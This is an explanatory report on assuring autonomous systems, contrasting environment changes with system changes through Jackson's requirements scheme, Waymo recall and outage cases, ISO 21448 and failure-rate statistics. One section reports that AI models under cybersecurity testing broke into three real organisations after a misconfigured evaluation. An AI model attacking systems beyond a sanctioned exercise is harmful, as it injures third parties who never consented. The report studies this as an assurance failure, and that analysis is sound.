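# External and internal threats to autonomous systems: unforeseen environments and self-modification

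## What assurance assumes, and the two ways it can fail

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones, insulin pumps that set their own dose, and software agents that run commands on someone's computer. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) uses a slightly stricter definition, in which the system reaches a set of goals by its own means while adapting to variations in its environment. Learning is one form of adaptation. This definition implies two sources of trouble. Because environments vary, the system will sooner or later meet conditions its designers did not plan for. And because the system adapts, after some months of use it may no longer be the system they tested.

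Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system will meet its safety requirements. Engineers usually present it as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as "this car will not hit pedestrians", and splits it into narrower claims until each one rests on something a person can check, such as a test result or a calculation. For the branch on requirements alone, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has the developer show that the requirements are well defined, complete, valid for the system and feasible, and then make a similar case for a machine-learning component, tracing its requirements back to those of the whole system.

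No developer can argue that a car is safe everywhere, so the safety case is limited to an operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, weather, speeds, users) for which the developer designed the system. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes a six-level scale of driving automation whose top two levels differ mainly in this domain. In Sifakis's summary, a Level 4 car drives itself only in limited areas or under special circumstances such as traffic jams, while a Level 5 car never needs a human.

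An assurance case therefore depends on two descriptions, one of the system and one of its environment, and either can go out of date. An external threat is a danger that arises because the environment departs from what the case assumes while the system stays the same. An internal threat is a danger that arises because the system has changed since the developer assured it. The change may be an update, which the developer makes and releases, or self-modification, which is a change to the system's parameters, memory, tools, workflow or code that results from its own operation. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) gives both dangers as reasons why mathematical proof has had limited impact on the assurance of autonomous systems, whose environments are partly unknown and can change unpredictably, and whose learning components may learn unsafe behaviour.

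### Environment, specification and requirement

The clearest account of how safety depends on the environment comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system must achieve before anyone builds it. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed the account in the 1990s. Zave later summed up their main paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", by writing that for requirements "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". Customers want something to be true in the world, and the computer is only a means to that.

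Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, illustrates this with a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the controller cannot set the car's position directly. It can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor. Where the car stops therefore also depends on facts about the equipment. The sensor at a floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is close enough. If the car coasts a full foot instead, the same controller, still working as designed, will leave it nearly four inches too high.

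Jackson writes the general relation as

E, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition in the environment that the customer wants the machine to make true. E is the set of environment assertions, which hold whatever the machine does. S is the specification, which describes the machine's behaviour at its interface with the environment and mentions only events and states that the two share. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from E and S. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021) explains that if the environment behaves as E describes, and machine and environment satisfy S, then R holds. Jackson also requires that the deduction use no further knowledge of the environment. Any other fact about the environment that the argument relies on must therefore appear in E, and omitting it leaves the argument incomplete even if the fact is true.

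E contains different kinds of statement. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* separates laws of nature, which always hold, from two kinds of assumption that can stop holding. Some are hypotheses about conditions, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. Others are expectations about people, such as that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. The paper's running example is an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver then wants to move off. Air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the brake can release when nobody intends to drive. The paper also cites the accident of an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in the rain, which it says might have resulted from an unstated assumption in the braking logic. The assumption was that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the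 runway, but a plane can slide on a film of water without its wheels turning.

Jackson thinks that even a more careful engineer could not write a complete E, because the physical world is informal and any general statement about it may have an unlimited number of exceptions. E also has to describe the world with the machine already running in it, and the machine may change traffic patterns or human habits in ways that are very hard to predict. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies the same scheme to machine learning, with D in place of E, and traces many failures to assumptions of this sort that engineers left underspecified, that did not hold in the world, or that changed over time.

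In these terms an external threat puts some other environment E′ in the place of E, and an internal threat puts some other system S′ in the place of S. The original deduction remains perfectly valid. It just no longer applies to the thing on the road. (Strictly, Jackson's S is a prescription, and an update that slows a machine down leaves the prescription where it was. The letter does its work here if one reads it as a description of the system as its developer assured it.)

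Some accidents fit neither pattern because the program contained a mistake from the start and never satisfied S. Jackson's example is the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose failures he attributes to relatively straightforward programming errors. In such cases the assurance was wrong from the beginning, even if nothing changed inside or outside the system.

### A car that has to stop within 30 metres

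Take a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) whose sensors pick out an obstacle 30 m ahead. R is that the car stops before it gets there. S is that the car brakes fully within 0.5 seconds. E is that the coefficient of friction μ, a number for the grip between tyre and road, is 0.7, a plausible value for dry asphalt. With v for speed, t for reaction time and g for gravity (9.81 m/s²), the stopping distance is

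d = v·t + v² / (2·μ·g)

where v·t is the distance the car covers before the brakes act and the other term is the distance it covers while braking.

| Case | Reaction time | Friction | Before braking | While braking | Total | Speed at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assured | 0.5 s | 0.7 | 7.5 m | 16.4 m | 23.9 m | has stopped |
| Ice | 0.5 s | 0.2 | 7.5 m | 57.3 m | 64.8 m | 11.7 m/s |
| Slower update, dry road | 1.2 s | 0.7 | 18.0 m | 16.4 m | 34.4 m | 7.8 m/s |

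On ice, the car hits the obstacle at more than 40 km/h even though the software satisfies S. The car also hits the obstacle after the update, at about 28 km/h, although the road matches E.

R fails in both cases, but different evidence would have given warning of each failure. Winter weather records for the district or a braking test on a slippery surface would have exposed the ice problem, but timing the software on a bench would have missed it. Replaying the same recorded scenes through the old and new versions would have shown the update's extra 0.7 seconds without driving a car, while weather data would not have helped. Track tests of the old version would have been misleading, because they would still have looked like good evidence after the update.

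E and S are also less independent than the formula suggests, because a change to S can alter which E is good enough, even when R still holds in the tested conditions. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the car can tolerate friction down to about 0.51. Suppose a milder update raises the reaction time to 0.7 s. On dry asphalt the updated car stops in about 27 m, which passes. The old version, on a poorer surface with friction of 0.55, stops in about 28 m, which also passes. But the updated car needs 31 m on the poorer surface, which is too far. The update has raised the minimum friction the car needs to about 0.59, and a developer who retests only on dry asphalt will not find out.

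This is one reason to keep the two descriptions tied together. Van Lamsweerde points out that an explicit argument from E and S to R lets engineers see which specifications must change when an assumption no longer holds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "living assurance specification", a machine-readable collection of environment assumptions and safety properties that testing, verification and run-time checks would all share. It presents this as a long-term objective, so there are no results yet to support it.

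Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in lecture slides for a course at the University of Waterloo, list three repairs for a failed deduction. One is to strengthen the specification. A car that slows to 9 m/s on ice stops in about 25 m, provided that it can detect the ice. Another is to strengthen the assumptions and prove them valid, which here means excluding ice from the operational design domain and showing that the car never meets any. The third is to weaken the requirement in consultation with the customer, which is an unattractive option when the obstacle is a pedestrian. Proving the assumptions valid is probably the hardest of these, and it is easy to postpone. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) states that an assurance case needs a further argument that its assumptions are valid and stay valid during operation, but it does not develop that argument. For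 the slow update, restoring the old version is an easier repair.

### Where the two threats differ

That last asymmetry is one of several, and they matter because they decide which defences are available.

| | External threat | Internal threat |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the timing? | Nobody on the project | The developer, for an update; the system's own operation, for a self-modification |
| Can anyone test the change before it takes effect? | Only if somebody has imagined it | Yes, because the new version exists before it acts |
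| What signal reveals it? | Inputs or physical responses that do not match the assumptions | A difference in behaviour between the old and new versions on the same inputs |
| Can anyone undo it? | Rarely; the system can slow down, stop or leave | Yes, by restoring the earlier version |
| Does it strike a whole fleet at once? | Usually not; conditions are local | Yes, for an update that every vehicle installs |

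None of these contrasts holds strictly.

*Timing.* People can't control when a frost comes, but a fleet manager who reads the forecast can decide whether to send cars out in it. An attacker, who is also part of the environment, chooses when to attack. Developers lose control over the timing of internal changes whenever a component belongs to somebody else. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) notes that third-party components may change without notice to the owner of the system that contains them. When a system learns from what it encounters, the environment also affects when it changes.

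*Testing.* A developer can test new software before releasing it, but only in the conditions that E names, so the test misses any condition, such as ice, that E left out. Self-modification can leave no time for testing, since a software agent that writes a note into its own memory may act on it a moment later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's distinction between learned AI and learning AI matches this difference in whether there is time to test. Weyns and colleagues try to restore that time by requiring the revised assurance argument to be complete before the system engages in operations that the previous one did not cover. Critical-systems engineering traditionally forbade change. Sifakis describes standards under which developers must fully establish a product's trustworthiness at design time and may not modify it afterwards, and aircraft makers who stockpile enough microprocessors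 for an estimated 50 years of production. He wrote in 2018 that Tesla's monthly software updates broke those rules.

A developer can use the car's log to tell the two braking failures apart, though they look identical to a bystander because the car stops too late in both. On ice the brake command comes on time but the car barely slows, while after the update the command comes late and the car slows normally. A developer who records only collisions and near misses cannot tell them apart. A difference between versions is not by itself a reason for alarm, since a new version of a learned component may differ from the old one in thousands of cases, most of them harmless.

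*Undoing.* People sometimes repair the environment, for example by gritting roads. Jackson uses the term "environment engineering" for problems that are solved by changing the world around the machine. Restoring an earlier version of the system is possible only if somebody kept one. It also discards anything useful the system has learned since, and it puts an old system back into a world that may have changed. Neither repairing the environment nor restoring the system reverses an injury.

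An environmental problem can affect a whole fleet, as when a fault in satellite positioning reaches every vehicle that relies on it. A bad update can do the same, but developers can limit its reach by releasing it to a few vehicles first. Self-modification instead tends to make the vehicles in a fleet differ from one another. A thousand cars that learn separately are in effect a thousand different systems, so an assurance case for one is only weak evidence about the rest.

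### Earlier versions of the distinction

Research on dependable computing has long divided faults into internal and external, though on a different basis. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system's environment as everything it interacts with, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. The boundary is where the system and its environment meet, although some systems, such as agents that rely heavily on outside services, have no obvious boundary. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error in the system's state, and it is internal or external depending on which side of the boundary it is on. A fault can exist without anything having changed. For example, a design flaw that has been in the code since the first release is an internal fault, which the paper calls dormant until something activates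 it.

Their taxonomy also challenges any neat division, because it holds that an external fault can harm a system only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the harm in. On this view, the ice caused harm only because the car was already unable to recognise ice and slow down. This seems right as a statement about causes. The E and S scheme instead concerns what has changed since the assurance work was done, which an engineer needs to know to decide which evidence is out of date. A frost invalidates the friction assumption but not the timing tests, while an update does the opposite.

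The two classifications treat updates differently. Avižienis and colleagues count every modification during a system's working life as maintenance, and maintenance as a form of development, so a bug in a new release is a development fault. But they класsify a wrong setting entered by an administrator while installing that release on a running server as an interaction fault, and all interaction faults are external. In the E and S scheme, both mistakes result in S′.

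Research on self-adaptive systems comes closer to this report's distinction. Such systems have a feedback loop that monitors the software and its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a new configuration and puts it into effect. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) traces a series of taxonomies from 2010, when David Garlan argued that engineers should treat uncertainty as a central concern throughout a system's life. The paper lists fifteen sources of uncertainty in four groups. Sources in the system itself include automatic learning and "model drift", which occurs when a system adapts but its engineers keep reasoning from a model of its former structure. Sources in the context include noisy sensors and surroundings that the available monitoring cannot determine precisely. The other two groups concern people and the system's goals. The entry for future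 goal changes has no counterpart in a scheme of two threats. A new regulation can replace R while the car and the road stay the same, and the old assurance case then shows only that the car meets a requirement that no longer applies.

"External" and "internal" have yet another meaning in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Marie Farrell and colleagues organised. It calls the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved issue and divides most of the specific difficulties into external and internal. The external difficulties include modelling an unpredictable environment and producing evidence that will satisfy the public and the certifiers. The internal ones concern how developers build the system, such as whether to use explicit rules or machine learning, and also include robots that reconfigure themselves. Developers face most of these difficulties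 before the system or its environment has changed.

Researchers in the field are fairly optimistic that adaptation, though it can be a source of internal threats, can also help address external ones. Hezavehi and colleagues surveyed 51 of them, and over 70% thought that engineers can build self-adaptive systems to cope with change that nobody anticipated. These are the opinions of people who work on such systems, and the same respondents listed open problems, especially where safety requirements are strict.

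## How a fixed system fails in conditions nobody foresaw

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why any list of environment assumptions will have gaps. People invent new objects after a system has gone into service. Developers short of time or money deliberately leave out some unlikely events and rely on something else, such as help from people nearby, to cover them. A product that sells worldwide ends up in places its developers do not know. No testing tool can work through every combination of conditions in a busy environment. And attackers look for whatever the developers did not prepare for.

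These reasons have the same result but little else in common. An object that nobody has invented yet is strictly unforeseeable, so even the most careful developer could not have listed it. A developer who has never visited a road may not know that it floods every spring, but a local bus driver would. A developer may also foresee an event and leave it out to save money.

The conditions that cause these failures can be sorted into three kinds. A condition is *unforeseeable* if nobody could have named it from what people knew at the time. It is *foreseeable but missed* if somebody could have named it, or did, and the developer made no provision for it. It is *foreseen but under-provided for* if the developer knew about it but gave the system an inadequate response. Each kind calls for different work. Searching harder for hazards helps only with the missed conditions, because the search cannot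 find the unforeseeable ones and the developer already knows about the under-provided ones. For conditions that nobody can predict, Marron and colleagues propose general rules that a system can apply to anything strange, such as slowing down when it cannot interpret what is happening.

Hindsight makes most things look foreseeable, so the evidence that counts is evidence from before the event. By that test, none of the four cases below was unforeseeable. (This tells us little about how common unforeseeable conditions are. A company that files a recall has to describe the defect, which is easier when the hazard already has a name.)

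### A known condition at an unplanned scale

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, stopping and then crossing in turn, as a human driver should. On 20 December, a fire at a PG&E substation blacked out roughly 30% of the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, by the company's count in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but many of the cars also ended up stopped in the road.

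Waymo and city officials explained how this happened at a hearing in March 2026, which The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both summarised. The trouble built up in steps:

1. At some dark signals, a car's software sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross. The assistant does not drive the car and only sends back advice.
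2. Early in the outage this worked. By evening the power was still off, the cars had met many more dark signals, and the number of requests shot up.
3. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, spread over Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. They took longer than usual to answer, and a backlog formed.
4. Cars that were waiting for an answer stood still at intersections and added to the congestion.
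5. Waymo's protocol is to get riders to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips and pause the service straight away. PG&E's estimates of when the power would return were also too optimistic.
6. Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency crews backed up as well. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.
7. Waymo suspended the service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

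People had to move Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the incident.

Accounts of the number of stalled cars differ because some confuse cars with stops. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo's data for the state regulator show 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Only a little over 800 cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once.

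A fairly small rise in demand can make a queue of this kind unmanageable. In an invented example, the assistants on duty can answer 20 requests a minute. Waits are short when the cars send 15 a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting and the newest will wait 15 minutes, though demand has risen by only two thirds. Experience below the limit therefore gives little warning of what happens above it. Waymo wrote that its confirmation checks had been effective in smaller outages, which is probably true but was poor evidence of how they would work in this one.

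Outside experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network and with it the cars' link to the assistants. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* listed that possibility and two others: that the cars' software rejected the assistants' advice, and that Waymo had no adequate way to sort and assign requests when there were more than its staff could handle. Smith also noticed in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. If one car has to move before the next can, answering requests in the order they arrive may clear very little. Waymo's account fits the queueing explanation, but outsiders cannot check much of it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined to give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline at a state conference in January. At the March hearing, the company would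 not disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

The cars relied on the environment assumption that a person would answer each request promptly, and that assumption failed. It depended on requests from different cars being largely independent. On an ordinary day, one car meets a broken signal and another meets an odd delivery van, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. During a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem on the same evening.

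(One may object that Waymo's own staff are hardly part of the environment. For the software in the car they are, since it can only send a request and wait. For the company they are part of the system. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars whom Fortune (2025) interviewed, took the company's side of that line. To him it looked like an "operational management failure", with the cars' own software apparently working.)

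Waymo had written a rule for dark traffic signals and had seen it work, but it had not prepared enough for a widespread outage, which was also foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time." Smith and fellow legal scholar Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency planning that covered "overwhelmed remote assistants", and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies of this sort.

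Waymo's remedy reduces the number of requests. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the supervisors that the company can now message the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that a car at a dark signal need not contact an assistant. Waymo also described more training for its hotline staff and a triage system for urgent problems. It had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, so the remedy gives up some of that caution when the streets are most confused. The remedy also relies on new assumptions, that somebody at Waymo recognises a regional outage in time and that an intersection without power is otherwise ordinary. The second assumption was false at many intersections during the blackout, where police officers were directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo later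 recalled its software over that situation, after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and the officer was then briefly out of view. Nothing published connects that collision with the blackout remedy, but it does show that the software had a weakness in handling officers at intersections.

In May 2026, staff at CPUC, the state regulator of passenger services, asked Waymo for its procedures during operational disruptions, and in August they approved the company's expansion into more of California, as CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records. San Diego's transit operator had cited the blackout and objected that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. The staff replied that another agency was responsible for the safe operation of the cars on the road.

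### A hazard the car detected and then drove into

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and kept driving, and the flood swept it away. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo states that on faster roads its vehicles may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that may be too deep to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, nearly the whole fleet.

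The car detected the water but chose the wrong response, so better detection would not have helped. It is unclear why slowing down seemed good enough, and Waymo's filing gives no cause. Slowing is a sensible response to many hazards, such as potholes, debris or a child near the kerb, because a slower car has more time to react and does less damage when it hits something. It is much less useful in deep water, where a car that enters slowly may still float away. Marron and colleagues suggest slowing down as a general rule for baffling situations, which relies on the same hidden assumption that the danger decreases as the car slows.

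The restriction to faster roads may have a simple explanation, though this is a guess. Let p be the probability that the water is impassable, L the loss if the car drives into impassable water, and c the cost of stopping for water it could have crossed. Stopping is the better choice when

p·L > (1 − p)·c, or equivalently p > c / (c + L)

If L is 99 times c, the car should stop whenever p exceeds 1%. On a fast road, c is larger because a stationary car may be hit from behind, so the threshold rises. If the designer sets c too high or L too low, the car will sometimes keep going when it should stop.

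Autonomous cars also make the opposite error, stopping for water that is safe to cross. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports witnesses' accounts of a Waymo in Austin that stopped for water over the road in early May and blocked traffic, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. Because the surface of water doesn't show its depth, a car that never drives into a flood will sometimes stop for shallow water.

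The design relied on the false assumption that a car can get through water in a fast lane if it goes slowly. Waymo had foreseen this condition too, since its software was built to detect flooded roads, but the car's response was inadequate. San Antonio is prone to floods, and a news report quoted in *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*, on Charles Kuffner's blog Off the Kuff, says this was the second recent case of a Waymo struggling with floodwater in the city.

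The Waymo case may not belong in this section. If Waymo's specification required the cars to stop for impassable water, the software never met it, and the fault was there from the start, as with the programming errors in the Therac-25. If the specification only required a lower speed, the software worked as specified, but the assumption about the world was false. The public documents do not show which was the case. Either way, nothing suggests that an update introduced the fault, since the recall covers systems produced from March 2022 onwards and lists all of them as defective.

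Waymo's first remedy was to shrink the operational design domain. On the day of the accident, it began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This works only if Waymo can predict where flooding will occur. In May the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so the restrictions apparently did not cover every case. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report with a proper remedy, which was then still under development.

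### A closed lane that resembles a free one

Seven weeks after the flood, Waymo decided on another recall, of 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver, because they sometimes entered construction zones and drove through at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In the other seven, all on 18 May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a lane and into the construction zones.

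Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These faults need different fixes. If the software does not recognise the zone, it treats the lane like any other, and the developer needs to improve detection. If it recognises the zone but gives priority to avoiding another hazard, such as a lorry drifting across from the next lane, better detection will not help and the developer has to change the ranking. The second fault is particularly serious near a closed lane, which usually has no traffic in it and so may appear to be the safest spot on the road to software looking for a way around other vehicles.

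Two assumptions about the environment failed. One was that the software would recognise road closures from the way road crews mark them. The other was that an empty lane next to a hazard is available to drive in. Marron and colleagues had described the second problem in 2020. They advised that a car in an empty lane beside a long queue should copy the other cars and join the queue, since the empty lane is probably blocked.

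Copying other vehicles can also fail. One night in April 2024, a Waymo car returning to its depot pulled over in a coned-off area on a San Francisco freeway ramp. Other vehicles followed it in, some with human drivers, and six Waymos got stuck, The San Francisco Standard reported in *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The first car's only other route was the freeway, which Waymo then allowed only with a human driver, so a limit on its operational design domain helped put it in the wrong place.

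Road works are among the most foreseeable hazards on a freeway, and the Phoenix closures were scheduled. The April events can be called foreseeable but missed, at least for the particular signs involved. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures, but the seven Bay Area events followed. The label does not fit these later events, because Waymo had already seen the hazard and had not prepared for it well enough.

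It tried again between 16 and 29 June, when every vehicle capable of driverless operation received new software. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and lowered the car's speed when it might already be inside one. The lower speed is useful even when the software fails to keep the car out. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It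 stopped using freeways across the United States, and on 19 November it filed a new recall over closed lanes, for which it did not yet have a remedy. Closures vary widely in their cones, signs and layout, so each fix may have covered the cases that prompted it without covering the next. The June software may also have caused the new failures, but the reports do not give the cause.

### A test environment that was connected to the real one

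The fourth case involves AI models and a false assumption about where they were running. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that models under test had broken into three real organisations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The company had misconfigured the evaluations, some of which dated back to April.

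To measure how well a model can attack computer systems, a developer gives it mock targets and counts how many it breaks into. The developer assumes that everything the model can reach in its environment is part of the exercise. If that assumption is false, a break-in that would otherwise only raise the model's score harms someone who never agreed to take part. The model may behave identically in both cases, which makes this an unusually pure example of an external threat.

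This failure is also hard for the system itself to notice. A car on ice gets a physical response that does not match its assumptions. But evaluators try to make mock targets realistic, and the more realistic a mock company is, the harder it is to tell from a real one. A model that has taken on a task as an exercise may well treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. The warning has to come from outside the model, such as from a record of which outside addresses the test machines are contacting.

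This failure was foreseeable. Evaluators know about the wider danger, which is why they use mock targets, but this particular mistake was missed even though wrong network settings are among the most common mistakes in computing. In one respect this is the least excusable of the four cases, because people had built the environment and could inspect it in advance, unlike next month's floods. An engineer can check before each run whether a test machine can reach the outside world.

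## Estimating before deployment what has not been foreseen

All four failures above involved conditions that somebody could have named in advance. Before releasing a vehicle, a developer also has to judge how much danger remains in conditions that nobody on the team has thought of. Carmakers have a voluntary standard for this work, ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It covers equipment that is dangerous without malfunctioning, because its specification has a gap or its sensors and software are not good enough for the situation. Malfunctions are covered by an older standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 also applies to remote assistance that affects the car's decisions, so a backlog like the one in San Francisco would fall under it.

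The standard calls the circumstance that exposes such a weakness a triggering condition. In one of ISO's examples, a road sign on a highway activates an existing weakness in an emergency braking system, which mistakes the sign for a car ahead and brakes.

Engineers who follow the standard sort scenarios into four classes:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The team has considered it and the car copes | The team knows that the car handles it badly |
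| **Unknown** | Nobody has considered it, but the car would cope | Nobody has considered it, and the car would behave dangerously |

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) explains that the aim is to make the class of unknown, hazardous scenarios as small as possible. Discovering a scenario makes it known, and changing the car can then make it non-hazardous. Whether a scenario is hazardous depends as much on the car as on the road, since a flooded lane is little danger to a car that stops in front of it.

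In the process that *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes, engineers first specify the system and its operational design domain, decide how much risk is acceptable, and look for weaknesses and the conditions that would trigger them. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any stage, they modify the system and repeat the process.

It is hard to know when to stop testing. ISO distinguishes an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres, from a validation target, such as an endurance run of so many hours without hazardous behaviour. Someone has to work out how long the run must be to show that the system meets the criterion. Birkemeyer and colleagues note that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no way to measure the size of the hazardous set.

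### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has the same unknown chance p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

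p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials can't show that.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to road deaths, treating each mile as a trial. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

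Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive these distances before releasing the cars, and that is still true. Driving them after release is more feasible, but by then the public is already sharing the road with the cars. Waymo's own figures, as reported by IIHS, a research institute funded by US car insurers, add up to about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about seven years, and Waymo's mileage had been growing quickly.

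The formula also assumes that trials are independent and alike, which is not true of a fleet's miles. Koopman points out in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that cars with the same software tend to react to a surprise in the same way, whereas human drivers vary. He adds that a 98% success rate at dark traffic lights is not very good across a thousand cars.

For a hazard that strikes a whole city, n should be the number of such events, regardless of how many miles the fleet drives during each one. With n this small, the approximation is inaccurate, and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If a fleet has come through ten blackouts without trouble, the upper limit on its chance of failing in the next is 26%. After one blackout, the limit is 95%. These limits assume that the next blackout resembles the earlier ones, but the one in San Francisco was much bigger than those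 Waymo had handled.

### Counting what has turned up only once

Failures are ideally rare, but harmless surprises are common, and how often each one recurs gives some information about the surprises still to come. The standard tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

Suppose a test fleet logs N unusual events, and engineers sort them by type, such as a mattress in the road, a loose horse, or a lorry carrying traffic lights. An event whose type occurs only once in the log would have been new to somebody who had seen only the others. If N₁ types occur once, a fraction N₁/N of the events would have been new in this sense. The next event will be compared with N others rather than N − 1, so N₁/N also estimates the probability that its type will be new.

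The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the chance that an event is of type i. The chance that type i appears exactly once in N independent events is N·pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Summing over all types and dividing by N gives

average of N₁/N = Σ pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

Each term on the right is the chance that an event is of type i and that none of the N − 1 events before it was. The sum is therefore the average chance that the next event after N − 1 events is of a new type. For large N, this is almost the same as the average chance after N events.

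In a log of 10,000 events with 120 types seen only once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%. Most new types are harmless, so to estimate the risk, the team also needs to know how often the car mishandles a type the first time it meets one. The log contains some evidence of this, because it includes the car's first encounter with each type. If the car mishandled one new type in twenty, the chance that the next event is both new and mishandled would be about 0.06%.

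The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort events into types. Few types will occur only once if every object in the road counts as the same type, but many will if a blue mattress and a white one count as different types. A reasonable rule is that two events belong to the same type when the same fix would deal with both. People will still disagree about particular cases, and a developer who wants a low estimate can get one by sorting coarsely.

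The estimate also does not show how many types remain unseen, which determines whether more testing is worthwhile. Here are two invented worlds that would both produce the log above, on average. In each, the other events are of common types that the fleet has met many times.

| | A few hundred rare types | Thousands of very rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rare types | 326 | 12,120 |
| Chance of each, per event | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
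| Seen once in 10,000 events | 120 | 120 |
| Seen twice | 60 | fewer than 1 |
| Chance that the next event is new | 1.2% | 1.2% |
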